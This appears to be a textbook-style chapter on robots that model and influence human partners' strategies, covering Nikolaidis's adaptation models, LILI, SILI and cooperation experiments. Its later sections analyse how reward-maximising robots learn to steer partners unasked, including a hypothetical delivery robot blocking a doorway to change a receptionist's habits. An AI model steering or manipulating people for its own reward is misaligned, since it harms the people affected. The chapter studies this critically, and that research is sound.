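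Participants then did a second task, in which they met the robot in a hallway and one of them had to step aside. Of those who had kept to their own strategy with the table, 79% did so again and 21% adapted. Of those who had adapted to the robot with the table, only 50% adapted in the hallway, though this was still more than twice the rate of the first group. A robot that carried its estimate of α from one task to the next would therefore misjudge half of the partners who had seemed flexible.

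The robot can also use speech to get the person to switch strategies. In a later version of the model, Nikolaidis uses a separate probability, c, that the person changes strategy after a spoken command. Someone may resist when the robot pushes the table the other way but switch willingly when the robot asks.

### Adapting without copying

People can adapt to a robot in ways other than adopting its strategy. Suppose a person and a robot are clearing a table, and the person learns that the robot can't lift the bottles. The sensible response is for the person to lift them rather than copy the robot. Nikolaidis and three colleagues developed a game-theoretic model for cases like this.

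Both partners receive the same reward, which depends on the pair of actions they choose. The robot knows the true rewards, while the person begins with mistaken beliefs about some of them, usually because the person doesn't know what the robot can do. In each round the robot acts and the person gives the best response according to those beliefs. α is now the probability that the person learns the true rewards for the robot's action after seeing it; otherwise the person learns nothing. Once the person has learned these rewards, they choose their own best response.

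This gives the robot a reason to do badly at first. In the table-clearing experiment it failed on purpose early in the task to show people what it couldn't do. Whether a lesson is worth its cost depends on how many rounds remain. Take an action that earns R₁ per round once the person understands it and C₁ before that, and a familiar alternative that earns R₂. If the person can learn in time to respond in the same round, trying the new action once, and going back to the familiar one if the person hasn't learned, earns on average

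αR₁T + (1 − α)[C₁ + R₂(T − 1)]

over T rounds, against R₂T for staying with the familiar action. Let R₁ be 10, C₁ 0, R₂ 5 and α 0.3. With three rounds left, the lesson earns 16 points on average and the familiar action earns 15. With two rounds left the figures are 9.5 and 10, so it is too late to teach.

Nikolaidis and his colleagues proved that when the robot can see immediately whether the person has learned, its best policy after a successful lesson is to keep using the best action the person has learned until the end. The robot never gains by saving a more valuable lesson for later, because teaching it earlier leaves more rounds to benefit from it. Planning is also fast in this case. If the robot has to infer from later behaviour whether the person has learned, each action can be new, uncertain or understood, so ten actions give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible situations.

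In the experiment, people cleared the table with the robot three times. Teams did significantly better when the robot allowed for people learning only part of what it showed them than when it assumed they learned everything. In simulations, the advantage shrank with more rounds, presumably because nearly everyone learns eventually.

### Choosing roles during the task

Researchers are still studying when a robot should lead. The survey *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes work on an assistive robot arm that estimates how willing its user is to change goals, then guides willing users and follows the preferences of unwilling ones. This is close to Nikolaidis's idea. The survey also covers methods that shift roles according to a person's fatigue and mental workload, so someone might lead in the morning and follow once tired.

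People may be willing to follow a robot even when they would rather lead. Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Human leading or following preferences*, studied how people's preference for leading or following affects their view of the robot and of the collaboration. A person who prefers to lead may still switch to following if the robot persists, and a model that records only the switch would misclassify this person as happy to follow.

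Leading can also mean walking ahead of someone. *LeadVLA* (2026) presents a robot that guides a person along a route and adjusts its movement to its follower. It had the highest success rate among the robot policies in its benchmark and worked in real places that it hadn't seen in training. It still fell well short of human guides when other people got in the way and it was unclear whom the robot was meant to lead. The person in this task has already agreed to follow, so the robot has to avoid losing them but doesn't have to change their strategy.

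### What the robot must know in advance

The Stackelberg planner needs the most detailed knowledge of the person, in the form of a reward function that covers every situation the two cars might get into. With this function, it can predict how the driver will respond to manoeuvres that nobody has tried. It doesn't need a list of strategies, because it computes the driver's behaviour from the reward and the traffic. But if the recorded driver was unusually cautious, the basic planner will continue to predict that every driver will be cautious.

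The leader-follower graph doesn't require a theory of why a person follows someone, but it does require more data, in the form of labeled examples of following. It also relies on the assumption that a team can be broken down into relationships between pairs of its members.

Nikolaidis's table-carrying robot can start with very little information about the individual because it estimates α as it goes. But the designer has to list the strategies in advance, assign each a value and provide a way to infer from a person's actions which one they are following. This is easy with a table that turns one way or the other. The game-theoretic version requires more information, because the robot must know both what the person wrongly believes and α, which stays fixed throughout the task.

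The bounded-memory model is also the closest of these to the latent dynamics f from the start of this subject. It can be written in the same form, although the changes happen from step to step within a task:

next z = the robot's strategy with probability α, or the present z with probability 1 − α

Here the designer has filled in the whole rule except for one number, α, so the robot can learn quickly, sometimes from a handful of responses. But it can't represent a person who switches only after a smooth ride, or one who gives way for a week and then gets tired of it. The second person's α falls over time, while the model assumes it is constant, so early cooperation would keep the robot's estimate too high for a while.

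A designer can write down two ways to turn a table, but nobody can list in advance all the ways a driver might come to deal with a car they meet every morning. This is a good reason to let the robot learn the strategies, and the rule that connects them, from experience.

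## Learning a partner's strategy from the robot's own experience

With LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), a robot learns its partner's strategy and how to influence it. The robot works from its own record of the states it passed through, the actions it took and the rewards it received in each round. Xie and colleagues give it no list of strategies and no reward function for its partner, and in some of their tests it never sees its partner.

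### A decision process with a hidden parameter

The formal setting is a *hidden-parameter Markov decision process*. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (Doshi-Velez and Konidaris, 2013) introduced it for tasks that are similar but not identical, such as swinging bats of different weights and lengths. An agent that has swung several bats shouldn't have to start from scratch with a new one. If it knew the new bat's weight and length, it would know how the bat will move, but it can't observe them. These hidden parameters stay the same during a swing and change only when the agent picks up another bat.

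Xie and colleagues put the partner in the place of the bat. They describe one interaction by the tuple

⟨S, A, Z, T, R, H⟩

where S is the set of the robot's states, A its actions, Z the partner's possible latent strategies and H the number of time steps. The strategy z enters through the other two items:

- **Transitions:** T(s′ | s, a, z) is the probability that the robot's next state is s′ after action a in state s.
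- **Rewards:** R(s, z) is the reward the robot receives in state s.

For the commuting car, z might be "follow" or "avoid". It affects the reward, because the car gets more reward when the driver slows down. It can also affect the transitions, for example if the driver blocks the car from changing lanes. z stays fixed for all H steps of the round.

In the 2013 version, the reward function is the same for every bat, since the agent always wants to swing it well. Xie and colleagues let the reward depend on z, because a robot's reward often depends on what its partner chose to do. They also changed how the next hidden parameter is chosen. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris draw each new bat at random, regardless of how the agent swung the last one. In Xie and colleagues' version, the partner's next strategy depends on what happened in the previous round, through the latent dynamics f. For example, a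 smooth drive today can make the driver more willing to follow tomorrow.

LILAC, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (2020), lies between these two. It also learns a hidden variable that changes over time and gives it to the policy as an input, so the robot can switch behaviour as soon as its estimate of the variable changes, without retraining. However, LILAC models changes in the variable as independent of the robot's actions. This is reasonable for weather or worn tyres, but it leaves out the effect of the robot's actions on its partner's strategy, which influence depends on. Xie and colleagues used LILAC as one of their baselines.

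### Predicting the next strategy

LILI has to estimate z before the round starts, when the only evidence is what happened earlier. It does this with a neural network called the *encoder*, which takes in the full record of the last interaction and produces a short list of numbers:

zᵢ = E(τᵢ₋₁)

A second network, the *decoder*, checks whether these numbers are any use. For each step of round i, it receives the robot's state and action together with zᵢ, and predicts the next state and the reward. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

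Σᵢ Σₜ log p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, zᵢ)

The inner sum runs over the steps in a round and the outer sum over rounds. The expression is higher when the decoder gives a higher probability to the states and rewards that occurred.

The decoder has access to the previous round only through zᵢ, so it can use information from yesterday's drive to predict today's rewards only if the encoder puts that information into those few numbers.

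In the lane-passing simulation, for example, the other car moves into the lane the learner took in the previous round. Suppose the learner goes left in two rounds. In one, it had gone left the round before, so it collides and loses a point. In the other, it had gone right, so it passes safely and loses nothing. A decoder given only the state and the action has to predict the same reward for both rounds. Its best prediction is −0.5, which is off by half a point each time. If the encoder's output includes the learner's previous lane, the decoder can predict both rewards exactly, so training pushes the encoder to include it.

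The networks were trained without labels showing that the other car has two strategies or which one it was using. They learn to predict the robot's own later states and rewards, which the robot records anyway. LILI needs only pairs of consecutive rounds. It can't detect a strategy that doesn't affect the robot's states or rewards, but missing such a strategy wouldn't lower the robot's reward in that round.

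In the latent dynamics, the next strategy depends on both the last strategy and what happened in the last round, but the encoder receives only the record of that one round. It can still predict well if the record reveals the last strategy. In one of the simulations, the robot looks for a hidden target, and its reward at each step is minus its distance from the target. Distances from three points that don't lie on a line fix a location on a flat surface, so the rewards collected along a curved path reveal where the target was. A car may learn much less about its driver from a single commute. Someone who has been losing patience all week might drive on Thursday exactly as they did on Monday, and the encoder would need a longer record to detect the change.

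### Choosing actions across interactions

The robot's policy, π(a | s, zᵢ), takes both the state and the predicted strategy as inputs, so it can choose different actions in the same state with different partners. Xie and colleagues train this policy with soft actor-critic, which they also use on its own as a baseline. Soft actor-critic trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each action.

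The policy maximises reward summed over many interactions:

max Σᵢ γⁱ E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, zᵢ) ]

The sum inside the brackets is the reward from one round of H steps. The outer sum adds up the discounted rewards of successive rounds.

The objective contains no separate reward for influence, but the encoder predicts the partner's next strategy partly from the robot's own actions in the current round. If slowing gently in one round tends to lead to a z that brings more reward in the next, the critic learns to value slowing gently. Whether a robot ends up steering its partner this way depends on the task and the partner.

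Training and playing go on side by side:

1. The robot plays a round, using the z predicted from the round before, and stores the record.
2. It draws pairs of consecutive rounds from its memory and adjusts the encoder and decoder so that the first round of each pair predicts the second.
3. It uses the same pairs to improve the policy and the critic.
4. It encodes the latest round to get the next z and plays again.

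At the start, the encoder is untrained, so z is meaningless and the robot acts more or less blindly. The predictions and the policy then have to improve together, while the partner keeps reacting to a robot whose behavior is changing.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version called *LILI (no influence)*. It has the same encoder and decoder and a policy that depends on z, but it maximises only the reward within a single round. It therefore anticipates the partner's strategy but ignores how its actions affect later rounds. This is the most informative comparison in their experiments, because any difference in performance between the two versions must come from the longer objective or from chance.

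The longer objective still has a limited reach. In *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022) point out that discounted reward effectively looks only about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, or 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. They tested LILI as a baseline with a partner that was also learning by trial and error which actions paid best. Two such learners may settle into one of several stable patterns, some better for both than others, and LILI often ended up in a worse one. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its short-sightedness and propose maximising the average reward over an unlimited future instead. However, they were comparing LILI with their own method, and a partner that never stops learning also fits poorly with LILI's assumption of a fixed rule, so discounting may not be the whole explanation.

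### Three simulated partners

In the first simulation, the robot is a point moving on a flat surface, and the partner is a target on the edge of a circle. The robot never observes the target. After each round, the target moves one step clockwise or anticlockwise around the circle, depending on whether the robot finished the round inside or outside it. The robot always starts from the same off-centre point. The top of the circle is the part of the edge nearest to that point, so the robot travels least when the target is there.

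Soft actor-critic went to the centre of the circle in every round, which is sensible for a robot that can't predict where the target is. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere on a circle of radius r, the centre is always r away from it, while any fixed point on the edge is about 1.27r away on average. LILAC made predictions, but they were inaccurate because it modelled the target as moving independently of the robot.

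LILI (no influence) found the target and went straight to it, wherever it was. The full version of LILI trapped the target near the top by stopping slightly short of it in some rounds and slightly past it in others. This worked because the target stepped one way when the robot finished inside the circle and stepped back when the robot finished outside.

The robot loses a little reward with each of these small misses, since it could have stopped exactly on the target. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot loses 2 points to travel when the target is at the top, 5 points in an average round with the target anywhere on the circle, and 0.5 points for missing on purpose. The greedy robot never misses and loses 5 points a round on average, while the influencing robot loses 2.5. A greedy robot has no reason to prefer either side of the line, so it leaves the target's next move to chance.

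This clearly demonstrates influence, because the two versions differ only in whether they count later rounds, and the resulting difference in behaviour makes sense only as a way of controlling the target's next move. The case is also about as easy as one could design, since the target follows one simple rule without error and never detects that it is going back and forth.

In the second simulation, the robot is a spacecraft that has to land on a hidden target, which alternates between two places. The project's website, *latent strategies*, shows soft actor-critic landing between the two, where the target never is, because it averaged over its experience as it did in the circle. LILI (no influence) predicted the correct side and landed there. The longer objective did not improve on this, because both sides were equally good for the robot.

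The third is the lane-passing task, where influence was also useless. In the rounds shown on the website, the plain learner goes left every time, which is the worst choice because the other car will always be there.

Only one of the simulations tests influence. The other two test whether the robot can use its own records to predict its partner, and they are good evidence that it can when the partner has a few strategies and chooses among them based on the last round. In a plain-language account published by Stanford AI Lab, the researchers acknowledge that the partners in their tests had only a few simple strategies, and that they don't know how well the method would scale to the more complex strategies they expect from people.

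### Air hockey between two robot arms

In the most demanding test, which used real hardware, one robot arm shot a puck across an air hockey table and another, the learner, tried to block it. The striker could aim left, middle or right. It followed a fixed rule of aiming away from where the learner had last blocked, and it never chose the same direction twice in a row.

The learner observed only the puck's vertical position, which doesn't show in advance which side the striker is aiming for, so it had to predict the next shot from the previous round.

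By modelling the striker's strategy, the learner blocked 91% of shots, compared with 44% for soft actor-critic. Some of this success came from the task suiting the method well, since the striker's rule depended on the last round and the learner's record of that round included its own position.

Xie and colleagues gave the robot a bonus reward for each shot it blocked on the left, so that it had a reason to influence the striker. Without the influence objective, the striker aimed left, middle and right about a third of the time each. With the objective, 41% of its shots went left, because the robot had learned to keep the striker alternating mostly between left and middle.

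The striker never aims at the same side twice in a row, so no learner could get more than 50% of its shots to go left. LILI raised the share from 33% to 41%, a little under half of the possible increase. The researchers counted the last 200 interactions, in which 41% is about 82 shots, compared with about 67 for an even split.

The average reward per interaction rose from 1.0 to 1.15, each with a margin of 0.05. The improvement is probably real, but it is much smaller than the initial gain from predicting the striker.

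The speed penalty in Sadigh and colleagues' driving experiment made the effect on the partner part of the goal. Here, the learner gets a bonus for blocking on the left but nothing for making the striker aim there. It had to discover that it could get the striker to aim left more often. The designers did give the learner its preference for the left, though, and they chose a striker that reacts to where the learner blocks.

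### What happened with a person

Xie and colleagues tested the learned policies against one human expert. The expert took 40 shots against each of two blockers:

| Blocker | Shots blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| LILI (no influence) | 29 of 40 | 73% |

If every shot were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance only once or twice in a hundred such tests, so predicting the opponent probably helped against this person. But the person had to follow the same pattern of strategies as the robot striker, and added only imperfect aim. The experiment shows that the prediction still works despite some human noise, but not that the robot can discover how a person changes strategy, because the researchers had fixed that in advance.

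Even this much noise hurt the predicting blocker, which stopped 73% of the person's shots, compared with 91% of the robot arm's. The plain baseline did about as well against the person (45%) as against the arm (44%), which suggests that the person's shots were no harder to stop for a blocker that doesn't model its opponent. When a shot goes astray, the puck goes somewhere the predicting blocker didn't expect, and the record of that round may also mislead its encoder about the next one.

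The full version of LILI worked well against another robot but proved too brittle for human opponents, and it never had a proper test against people. Its greedy counterpart did work against a human player.

The likely explanation is that influencing the striker narrowed the robot's experience. Once LILI had the striker alternating between left and middle, the robot faced few shots to the right and got little further practice at blocking them. The greedy version faced shots to the left, middle and right equally often. Influence also depends on the robot's position leading to a particular shot, which sets up the robot's next position. A person who aims left but hits the middle breaks this sequence and puts the robot in a situation it had learned to avoid. Xie and colleagues didn't test this explanation against others.

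Sagheb and colleagues point out that LILI keeps a single best estimate of the partner's strategy and acts as if it were correct, which would make such surprises worse. They argue that methods like LILI assume the hidden state will become known anyway, so unlike Sadigh's car, they have no reason to take an action just to learn more. This hardly matters against a striker with a fixed rule, because the robot learns nearly everything from one round. But with a person who misses now and then, a robot would be better off if it could represent "probably left, possibly middle".

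The second reason for the missing evidence is that the COVID-19 pandemic prevented Xie and colleagues from running the user study they had planned, as they explain in the appendix. A study might have shown how badly the influencing policy did with ordinary players, or whether training with people could have made it more robust. Without one, the paper has no measurements of learned influence on people.

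Later work suggests that the problem would have shown up. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, which introduced a rival method, reports that LILI and SILI work between robots but fail to influence people. It attributes the failure to both methods' assumption that every partner reacts by the same rule.

Training with people is also difficult because the robot needs so many interactions. The website's map of target positions in the circle task covers only the final 500 interactions, and the robot had been learning for some time before that. A commuting car that met its driver once a day would need more than sixteen months to collect 500 interactions, and the driver would probably have changed by then.

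### What z stands for

The encoder is trained only to help predict the robot's own states and rewards in the next round, so z does not necessarily represent the partner's intention, although the name "latent strategy" suggests that it does. Sagheb and colleagues list several things such a variable could represent, including the person's willingness to adapt, their strategy for the task and their preferences. Xie and colleagues took their inspiration from people, who seem to get along with others without modelling every movement, presumably by keeping track of something simpler. That is a reason to try a compact z, but it does not show what z will contain.

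The numbers have no fixed meaning. Suppose the encoder produces 1 when the driver is about to follow and −1 when the driver is about to avoid the car. Swapping the two values would work just as well, provided the decoder swapped them too. Two training runs with the same partner can therefore produce different codes. To work out which strategy a value of z represents, a designer would have to compare it with what the partner did next.

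A single value can also cover different states of mind. One driver may slow down behind the car because they trust it, and another because it makes them nervous. If both slow by the same amount, the car earns the same reward, and telling the drivers apart doesn't improve the decoder's reconstruction. The difference may matter next month, when the nervous driver finds another route. But the decoder only reconstructs the coming round, so training on reconstruction doesn't push the encoder to represent that difference.

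Some of what z contains may not come from the partner. If the road is wet for several days in a row, yesterday's long braking distances help to predict today's. The encoder will then pass on that information, and the robot will treat the weather as part of the driver's strategy. This doesn't harm the predictions, but it would mislead anyone who took a change in z as proof that the robot had changed the driver's strategy.

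What z captures also depends on the robot, so two robots that drive with the same person could learn different sets of "strategies". If a car's reward depends only on the speed of the driver behind it, z doesn't need to represent whether that driver is annoyed. It would need to if the car had a microphone and were penalized when the driver honked. The robot's behavior matters too. If it never merges in front of anyone, its records don't contain drivers' reactions to a merge, and z doesn't need to predict them.

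In the simulations, researchers can check z against the target's position or the other car's lane, because they programmed these. With a person, they have no such record and can establish only that z predicts behaviour. Two quite different accounts of the person's thinking may predict that behaviour equally well.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduced TALENTS, a system for a cooperative cooking game. Its encoder also compresses recent play into a short code, but its decoder has to predict the partner's next several actions. The code therefore describes what the partner does, whether or not it affects the learner's reward. The researchers then group similar codes into clusters and treat each one as a type of partner. During a game, the system compares the actions predicted for each type with the partner's actual moves, and shifts its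 estimate of the partner's type towards those with accurate predictions.

This makes z easier to interpret, since someone can watch the partners in one cluster play and describe what they have in common. But unlike LILI, TALENTS has to observe the partner's actions. It also learned its clusters from artificial players without any human data, so a person with an unfamiliar style gets matched to whichever cluster predicts them best. And a cluster is still a pattern of behaviour, which people may follow for different reasons.

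Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, define z by hand. In their lane-merging task, z is the set of weights that a driver places on competing concerns, such as making progress and avoiding a collision. A separate variable, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and represents how the driver sees the robot, from assertive to defensive. Drivers who think that the robot will give way are expected to put more weight on progress. The model turns these weights into predictions by making an action less likely the more it costs the driver:

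probability of action a ∝ exp(−η · z · c(a))

Here c(a) lists the action's costs in progress and safety, z · c(a) is their weighted sum, and η sets how consistently the driver prefers actions with a lower sum. The robot estimates z from the driver's actions and estimates φ partly from how the two cars have moved around each other.

A designer can interpret this z directly. A higher weight on progress represents a driver who is more concerned with getting ahead. But that meaning comes from the designers' assumptions. The model has no weight for irritation, so a driver who speeds up out of irritation will also appear to value progress more. The clear label on Mun and colleagues' variable may therefore be wrong about the person. LILI's variable can't be mislabeled in this way because it has no label, and it implies nothing about the person beyond its predictions.

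The separate variable also lets Mun and colleagues penalise the robot when drivers come to see it as easy to exploit, because the model contains an estimate of what drivers believe about the robot. With Xie and colleagues' LILI, the designer can reward only outcomes such as the driver's speed, so nothing in the robot's objective favours a car that drivers trust over one that frightens them.

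## Why a reward-maximising robot starts to steer its partner

In the circle task, nobody rewarded LILI for controlling the target, yet it learned to trap the target near its own starting point. Xie and colleagues expected something like this, because they argue that maximising reward over many interactions "naturally motivates" a robot to influence its partner. The argument needs four premises:

1. The robot's objective counts reward from later interactions.
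2. The robot earns more against some of its partner's strategies than against others.
3. The robot's actions affect which strategy the partner follows next.
4. The robot can learn how they do so from the experience it gets.

If all four are true, an action that brings the robot less reward now can raise its total reward by leading the partner to a strategy that brings more later. Training pushes the policy towards actions that raise the total, including these, even if no designer thought of them.

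### When a premise fails

A robot that maximises reward only within the current interaction gains nothing by giving up reward now to get more in later ones. Designers decide whether later interactions count when they choose where a training episode ends, and they may do so without thinking about influence. Suppose a delivery robot meets the same receptionist every day. If each delivery is a separate episode, the robot learns to make that delivery quickly. If an episode lasts a month, the robot might learn to block the doorway, which slows its deliveries in the first week but speeds them up once the receptionist starts propping the door open.

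The second premise fails in LILI's landing and lane-passing tasks because all the partner's strategies gave the robot equal reward. In both tasks, the influencing version did no better than the greedy one. The third premise also fails in the landing task, because the target switches sides whatever the robot does.

If only the fourth premise fails, steering would increase the robot's reward, but the robot doesn't learn this. This happened with LILAC in the circle task because it modelled the target as moving independently of the robot.

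### How much the future has to count

Even when all four premises hold, steering may lose the robot more reward than it gains. In an example with invented numbers, a driver has two strategies. In strategy A, the driver passes the commuting car, and the car earns 1 point a round if it goes along. The car can instead use the round to try to change the driver's strategy. The attempt earns 0 points and succeeds with probability p, in which case the driver switches to strategy B from the next round. In strategy B, the driver follows the car and the car earns b points a round. After each round of B, the driver returns to A with probability q.

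A car that always goes along with strategy A earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). For a car that tries to steer whenever the driver is in A, let V_A be the expected total starting from A, and V_B the expected total starting from B. Each is the reward from this round plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

V_A = 0 + γ[pV_B + (1 − p)V_A]

V_B = b + γ[qV_A + (1 − q)V_B]

Solving the two equations for V_A gives

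V_A = γpb / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γp + γq)]

Steering pays when this is more than 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − γ)(1 − γ + γp + γq) leaves γpb > 1 − γ + γp + γq, which rearranges to

γ > 1 / (1 + (b − 1)p − q)

For b = 3, the thresholds are:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds (p) | Chance that the driver reverts (q) | Steering pays when γ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/2 |
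| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | no value below 1 |

In the last row, even a perfectly patient car gains nothing by steering. Over many rounds, a steered driver spends a share p/(p + q) of the time in strategy B, so the car averages bp/(p + q) points a round. With p = 0.5 and q = 1, this average is 1 point, the same as the car would get by going along. In general, steering can't beat going along unless (b − 1)p is greater than q.

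The first three premises correspond to parts of the formula. The inequality fails if γ = 0, because the car ignores future rewards; if b = 1, because both strategies give the same reward; and if p = 0, because the car can't influence the driver.

The thresholds are fairly low. Reinforcement learning often uses discount factors of 0.9 or more, and at 0.9 the car would steer in the first three rows. With p and q both 0.5, it would earn 13.5 points in total by steering and 10 by going along. So if a partner is reasonably easy to influence and the better strategy earns a good deal more, an ordinary discount factor is enough to make the robot steer.

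The formula doesn't cover the fourth premise, because it applies to a car that already knows p and q. A car that has to learn them earns 0 while it experiments. If p is 0.1, there is about a 35% chance that ten attempts will all fail, and a car that gives up then will wrongly conclude that the driver can't be steered.

### Rewarding a steady partner

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), is meant to spare the robot some of this learning. It rewards the robot for keeping its partner on one strategy, so that the robot has to learn only one good response. They compare this to beach volleyball. When the ball falls between two teammates who keep changing their minds about who should play it, one of them can take a clear step back, so that the other learns to go for the ball. This is easier than trying to guess what the other will do.

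SILI trains an encoder and a decoder as LILI does, and then compares the codes for two successive rounds. The reward for stability is the distance between them with a minus sign, and the robot maximises a weighted average of this and the reward for its task:

R_stable = −d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁)

R_total = (1 − β)R_task + βR_stable

The weight β runs from 0, where only the task counts, to 1, where only stability counts. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.5 in their main experiments.

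In several tasks, measuring the distance between strategies on a continuous scale made the reward too noisy to learn from. In most of the experiments, the encoder therefore sorted the partner's strategies into categories, because it is easier to tell whether two strategies belong together than to measure exactly how far apart they are. The robot lost a point only when the category changed.

The stability reward can replace the second premise, because it gives the robot a reason to prefer some changes in its partner to others even if the task doesn't. The first premise is still needed. The encoder predicts the partner's strategy for each round from the previous round, so the robot's actions in one round can't affect its stability reward until the next, and a greedy robot, which maximises only the current round's reward, would ignore that effect.

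Because the robot never observes its partner's actual strategy, it also gets a reward for the stability of its own predictions of that strategy. An encoder that gave every round the same code would get a perfect stability score even if the partner's strategy kept changing. Training the encoder to predict the next round's states and rewards discourages this, because a constant code would make those predictions worse.

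### What SILI learned

Wang and colleagues tested SILI on seven simulated tasks with programmed partners, not people. They report most results as learning curves, with few exact figures.

Four of the tasks are versions of the hidden target on a circle. Here the target jumps to its next position only if the robot finishes a round inside the circle, so the robot can hold it still by stopping just outside. In another task, a robot arm reaches for one of three places on a table, and the partner keeps to the same place if the arm ends the round high enough. Wang and colleagues liken this to a robot waiter that moves its arm away from the dish to avoid intimidating the diner.

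In the driving task, a fast car has to pass a slower one on a three-lane road with a hazard in the middle lane. If the fast car moves left early enough for the other driver to react, the slow car keeps right in the next round. Otherwise the slow car cuts into whichever lane the fast car used last time. SILI was the only algorithm in the comparison that learned to avoid every collision.

In most of these tasks, the partner's strategies were equally good for a robot that knew which one its partner was following, so by the second premise steering should have gained the robot nothing. SILI still earned more than LILI, because a robot that has to guess the strategy does better with a steady partner. In the version of the circle with three target positions, a robot that was told the target's position did as well as SILI without holding the target still. The second premise should therefore compare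 what the actual robot can earn against each strategy, given what it knows and has learned, rather than what an ideal robot could earn.

The remaining task gives the clearest evidence on the fourth premise. The robot has to find one of three landmarks with the help of a speaker, whose code for naming the landmarks keeps changing unless the robot makes a detour to go near the speaker. SILI learned to make the detour at around interaction 250 and then learned to use the steady code to reach the right landmark. LILI began to make the same detour at around interaction 1,250, but its task reward dropped and it stopped.

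SILI's higher task reward shows that the robot trained with LILI missed a behaviour that would have raised its reward. The detour lowers the robot's reward at first and raises it only after the robot has learned to use the code. SILI's extra reward makes up for the early loss. So a reward-maximising robot doesn't always learn to influence its partner, even when doing so would raise its reward, and a designer who wants this influence may have to reward it separately.

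Rewarding stability can also reduce the robot's task reward. In an invented example, a steady partner earns the robot 2 task points per step, while a changing partner earns it 3 but incurs a 1-point penalty for instability. The robot earns more total reward with the steady partner when (1 − β) × 2 is greater than (1 − β) × 3 − β, that is, when β is above 0.5. Choosing the steady partner then gives it a third less task reward than the changing partner would.

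Wang and colleagues included a related choice in one task, which is set on a circle. The robot starts near two positions where the target won't stay, and a position where it will stay is further away. SILI went to the distant position and did better than the other algorithms, which kept going to the nearby ones.

They also varied β in the circle with three positions. Below 0.4, the robot didn't learn to hold the target still, and above about 0.8, it held the target still but didn't go to it. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it during training, so that the robot first learns to keep its partner's strategy stable and then learns the task.

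A robot can't stabilise some partners' behaviour. The air hockey striker in the LILI experiment never aimed in the same direction twice in a row, so no reward for stability could have kept it on one shot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave open how a robot might stabilise a person's behaviour.

### Rewarding any effect

SILI rewards one particular effect on the partner. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) uses a broader reward, giving an agent a bonus for changing what other agents do. The agent considers other actions it could have taken and uses a learned model of the other agents to predict how they would have responded. The more its actual action changed their behaviour compared with these alternatives, the larger the bonus. This rewards the agent for having an effect, whether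 or not the effect helps with the task. In games where individual and shared interests conflict, agents trained with the bonus earned more as a group than strong baseline agents, which often failed to learn at all. In another experiment, the bonus trained agents to use a communication channel. But all the agents were learning programs, and an agent rewarded for any effect on a person could earn its bonus just as easily by being a nuisance as by helping.

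### Learning fast enough for a person

Few people will play thousands of rounds with a robot while it learns how they respond. In *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner* (2015), Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues tested whether two faster algorithms could learn to cooperate with people within about fifty rounds.

Their first game was a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They built it as a maze with four gates. If both players headed for the shortest route, through gate A, they blocked each other and got 7 points each. If both took gate B, they got 16 each. If one took A and the other tried B, the first got 22, while the second had to go the long way round and got 0.

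A robot stuck in mutual defection here faces nearly the same choice as the commuting car. It can keep earning 7, or try gate B and earn 0 in the hope that the person will follow. Dividing all the payoffs by 7 gives b ≈ 2.3. If the person would follow half the time and then never go back, trying gate B is worthwhile when γ is above about 0.61. If the person would follow only one time in ten, the threshold rises to about 0.89.

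In the second game, the players took turns choosing from nine blocks until each had three. Their best joint strategy was for one player to take all the squares for 40 points while the other took the triangles for 10, then to swap roles in the next round. Each player would then average 25 points per round.

One of the algorithms, CFR, comes from computer poker. The other, mega-S++, chooses between ready-made strategies, which its designers call experts. It keeps an aspiration level, a running estimate of what it should be able to earn, and stays with an expert that meets it. After each round the level moves towards the latest payoff R:

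new aspiration = λ × old aspiration + (1 − λ) × R

With λ = 0.9, an aspiration of 16 drops only to 15.1 after a payoff of 7, so the algorithm keeps searching for a higher payoff for a while instead of settling for mutual defection. Some of its experts cooperate but punish a partner who doesn't, so its designers had given it ways to steer its partner.

Forty-eight people took part in the first study. Twelve played with each algorithm and 24 played with each other, for 54 rounds of the maze and 51 of the block game. Players didn't know who their partner was and couldn't talk. They earned money for their points. Neither the algorithms nor the people cooperated reliably. In the maze, mega-S++ often ended up in mutual defection but kept trying gate B every few rounds.

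For the second study, Oudah and colleagues recruited another 48 people and added *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing and bind nobody. A small humanoid robot called Nao sat in front of the player and spoke for mega-S++. One version only commented on what had happened, for instance by praising a good round or calling the player a buffoon. The other also announced plans. It proposed cooperation, warned that it would punish any departure from it, and said when it had forgiven the player. The numbers of pairings, out of twelve, that reached the most cooperative outcome were:

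| Pairing | Maze | Block game |
|---|---|---|
| CFR and a person, silent | 0 | 0 |
| mega-S++ and a person, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| mega-S++ and a person, comments only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| mega-S++ and a person, comments and plans | 9.5 | 9 |
| Two people, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Two people, talking | 12 | 7 |

Over the last ten rounds, mega-S++ earned significantly more when it announced plans than when it was silent (p = 0.003). With comments alone the gain was not significant (p = 0.234).

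People in the second study also knew they were playing with a robot, so speech may not explain all of the difference between the silent and talking versions. But both talking versions used the same Nao, and the one that announced its plans did far better than the other in both games. With twelve people in each group, the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

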